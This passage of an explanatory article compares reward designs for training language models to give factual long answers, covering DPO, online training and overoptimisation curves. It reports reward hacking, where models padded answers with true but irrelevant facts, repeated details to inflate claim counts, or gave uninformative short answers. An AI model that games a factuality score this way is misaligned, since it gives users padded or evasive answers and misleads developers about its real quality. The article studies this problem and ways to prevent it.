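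The short answer about stale bread has four true claims out of four, and the long one has seven out of eight. Their scores depend on the weights:

| Weights | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only (λ = 0, μ = 0) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Slight weight on detail (λ = 0.01, μ = 0) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| More weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Relevance (λ = 0, μ = 0.1), if the judge prefers only the long answer to the reference | 0.80 | 0.88 |

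The long answer scores higher than the short one once λ exceeds about 0.05, even though it includes false advice about the refrigerator. The relevance bonus of 0.1 raises the reward as much as correcting about four false claims in a 40-claim answer. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also lowers the scores of very short answers, so even the "precision only" reward slightly favours length.

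VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow when training has to wait for the result. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs. Online training needed 16,000 checks, for four answers to each of 4,000 questions, while building the preference pairs needed 40,000, for ten answers to each.

### Equal accuracy, unequal quality

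The results are averages over the six question sets. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's to give the win rate.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised training | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised training, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

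Training on the pairs worked as well for accuracy as training against the live checker. Each method had the higher precision on three of the six question sets. The length condition also seems to have worked, since the DPO model gave more supported claims than the original model. A lack of detail therefore can't explain the DPO model's low win rate.

The online model's win rate against the original model was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but it averaged 50.4% on the other four sets, where the two models were about equal.

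The comparison between pairs and online training also involves a change in the reward. The researchers chose the pairs for precision alone, while the reward for the online model in the table also included the relevance bonus (λ = 0 and μ = 0.1). The closest check is an online run that rewarded only precision. It had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO and 11 points below online training with the relevance bonus. The bonus may therefore account for about two thirds of the difference, but nobody ran DPO on pairs chosen for both precision and relevance.

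### True claims that don't answer the question

The researchers trained further online models with different weights:

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Factual precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
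| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It also made 63% more supported claims than the original model, so it was far better on the two usual measures of factual quality. The researchers found that it had added general statements to its answers that were true but had little to do with the question.

An early version of the model did this in an extreme form. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.) One true claim by itself earns a precision score of 1/2. The model can nearly double its reward, to 21/22 or 0.95, by adding 20 true facts about immigration law, even if it knows nothing more about Wildes.

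The relevance bonus mostly fixed this, but with λ at 0.1 the problem came back. One published answer from the main model, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, leaves out a founder's name and a count of emergency visits that the original model had made up. It also gives the hospital's address and founding date twice each, and a claim counter may well count the repeats.

No person judged any of these answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites cost as the reason, but at FActScore's rate of $4 per answer, people could have checked 100 answers from each of two models for $800, which seems modest for an experiment that used 72 high-end GPUs. The evaluation did use different models from training, with its own version of VeriScore and GPT-4o instead of Llama as the judge, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned one program's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore ignore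 relevance, and both judges answer nearly the same question, so the evaluation measures much the same qualities that training rewarded.

### Overoptimisation, with and without a reward model

If GPT-4o's preferences are a fair measure of quality, these results are an example of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the effect a mathematical form. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. The gain in true quality, as judged by the reward model that stood in for people, followed these curves:

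$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand curve is for picking the best of *n* answers, and the right-hand one is for reinforcement learning. In both, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors offset the gain. (This β is not the constant in DPO.) With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain from picking the best answer peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10.

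For quality to fall like this, the score must have errors that training can exploit. A claim counter that gives full credit for facts about immigration law has this kind of error. Random error alone can't produce the fall, because if a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, raising the score also raises quality, only more slowly.

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO and two related methods to train models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. When the constraint on this movement was loose, most runs peaked within the first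 quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimised soonest. A correction for length changed the trade-off between movement and win rate but didn't prevent the decline, which fits Meta's experience with length-matched pairs.

They also found that a DPO model's accuracy in ranking the pairs was a poor guide to the quality of its answers, so a developer can't find the peak in quality by watching the training loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a similar early peak, after 30% to 40% of the data, for several methods of this type. A sensible precaution is to save copies of the model during training and compare their answers. Meta's win rates come from the end of training, so an earlier copy of the DPO model might have done better.

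Adding more pairs would help only slowly, because the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved also applies to DPO. With *p* at 1% again, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of about 4.3 for 3,700 pairs and 6.6 for 37,000. This is only a rough guide to Meta's case, because the proof assumes that quality plays no part in choosing which answers to compare, whereas Meta looked for pairs with large gaps in quality.

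### Two rewards, each with pairs and online

A team at Baidu ran a comparison that the Meta experiment lacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with two different rewards, using both DPO and GRPO for each. One reward was FActScore. The other was their own knowledge-consistency reward, which encourages a model to state the true facts it already knows. Most of the work happens before training:

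1. The pretrained model writes eight answers to each question.
2. Software extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor points, become a checklist of about 11 facts.
4. A small model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without searching.

The main part of the reward is then

$$R = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}}, \qquad \kappa + \gamma + \mu = 1$$

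*R*_recall is the share of all checklist facts that the answer states correctly. *R*_precision is the share it gets right among the checklist facts it addresses. *R*_truth is the small model's average score for all the answer's claims. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

Facts about immigration law wouldn't be on a checklist for Leon Wildes, so they wouldn't raise recall, although they could still raise the average truth score. The checklist contains only facts that the model stated itself. This should avoid the problem in FLAME's pilot, where training on unfamiliar facts taught a model to make things up. Because scoring an answer this way needs no search, it takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore.

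These are the results on LongFact. Recall is calculated as in F1@K, with *K* set to 64. The win rate is against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Reward | Training | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| FActScore | DPO | 76.5% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| FActScore | Online | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| Knowledge consistency | DPO | 77.9% | 43.2% | 56.9% |
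| Knowledge consistency | Online | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |
| FActScore plus number of claims | Online | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |

Switching from DPO to online training lowered the win rate by 18 points with FActScore and raised it by 22 with the knowledge-consistency reward. So neither method is simply better. Online training seems to magnify the effects of the reward, good or bad, which makes preference pairs the safer choice when the score is known to leave something out. (The comparison isn't perfect. The online version of the new reward included the terms for quality and length, and the pairs didn't.)

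The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from rewarding detail. Adding a simple count of claims to FActScore raised the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%, while in Meta's experiment a reward for detail lowered it. The judges' instructions may explain the difference. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so an answer with more facts had an advantage. Meta's judge compared how well the answers followed the instruction, which extra facts help less with.

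### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a much simpler score, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, Meta's researchers collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads them alongside the whole answer. The model doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes checking two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

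This binary reward removes the incentive to pad answers. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises its precision from 90% to 95%, but its reward stays at 0. An answer without errors already scores 1, so padding can't help it either. The reward also doesn't penalize true claims that the documents omit, but it misses invented details that no document contradicts.

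The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B. For DPO, they built pairs by nearly the same rule as Meta, choosing from eight answers the two with the largest gap in VeriScore precision whose lengths were within 10% of each other. The error rate in the table is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about other subjects. The win rate is from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

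| Training | Error rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Online, AI judge's rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

DPO did little harm to quality here, but it also improved accuracy much less than in Meta's experiment. Online training on VeriScore greatly improved accuracy but greatly reduced quality, as Meta's DPO had. Across the two studies, the loss of quality seems to depend more on how far training raises a precision score than on whether the score is used to build preference pairs or in online training.

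The binary reward avoided most of that loss. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The claims the model had learned to leave out were mostly false. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, so the model can't have improved simply by making up claims that the documents didn't contradict.

Like F-DPO's yes-or-no label, the binary reward favours short answers. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps them from becoming too short. When one test used a weak penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty stopped this. The researchers also tried converting VeriScore to a yes-or-no score, counting only contradicted claims as errors, and having the checker rate answers from 0 to 10. All three lowered answer quality, so the benefit seems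 to come from combining a whole-answer check with a binary score.

The binary reward is inconvenient for building preference pairs, because each pair needs one answer that passes and one that fails. If each answer to a hard question has a 5% chance of passing, eight answers will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), in which case the question yields no pair. For this reason, Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't try the reward with DPO.

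### Marking doubtful steps in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know*, a newer paper from Peking University and Microsoft, uses a fact checker to write training examples rather than to supply a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, is meant to let a model consider uncertain ideas while it reasons but leave them out of its answer.

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning. A program marks the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, with 40% to 50% working best.
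3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, without adding anything new.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the reliability marks and the rewritten answer.

After training, the model marks its own reasoning without a checker. Smaller models go through another round, in which a larger model trained the same way corrects their predictions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added no new information. Each original answer and its rewrite could form a preference pair, similar to the pairs FenCE made from revised answers, but the researchers trained only on the rewrites.

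They compared their method with both Meta's reward and the binary reward. The table gives averages over five sets of long-form questions. Recall is again calculated as in F1@K, with a separate *K* for each kind of question.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: precision / recall | Qwen3-8B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% / 67.7% | 60.2% / 79.4% |
| Online, Meta's reward | 63.0% / 80.6% | 60.3% / 78.0% |
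| Online, binary reward | 62.6% / 81.0% | 62.7% / 76.2% |
| Calibration-aware | 70.4% / 79.0% | 70.8% / 73.1% |
| Calibration-aware, with further round | – | 69.7% / 76.8% |

Calibration-aware training raised precision by 8 to 11 points before any further round. Recall fell somewhat for Qwen but rose for Llama. The Qwen models' answers were less than half as long as before and took 21% to 37% less time to generate. However, GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the VeriScore evaluation, so errors it doesn't recognise could remain in the training answers and be missed in the evaluation.

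The results for the two older rewards are more surprising. Meta's reward had raised Llama's precision by 23 points in the original experiment but barely changed it in this rerun. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues had cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 76% to 46% with the binary reward, while the rerun left precision at about 30%. Some of the gap may come from different training questions and a different checker. Part of Meta's gain also came from teaching Llama to reason, which the model in the rerun had already learned before the comparison began. And researchers testing a new method have less reason to tune the older ones carefully. These rewards evidently depend on details of the setup, so a developer who adopts one may not get the published gain.
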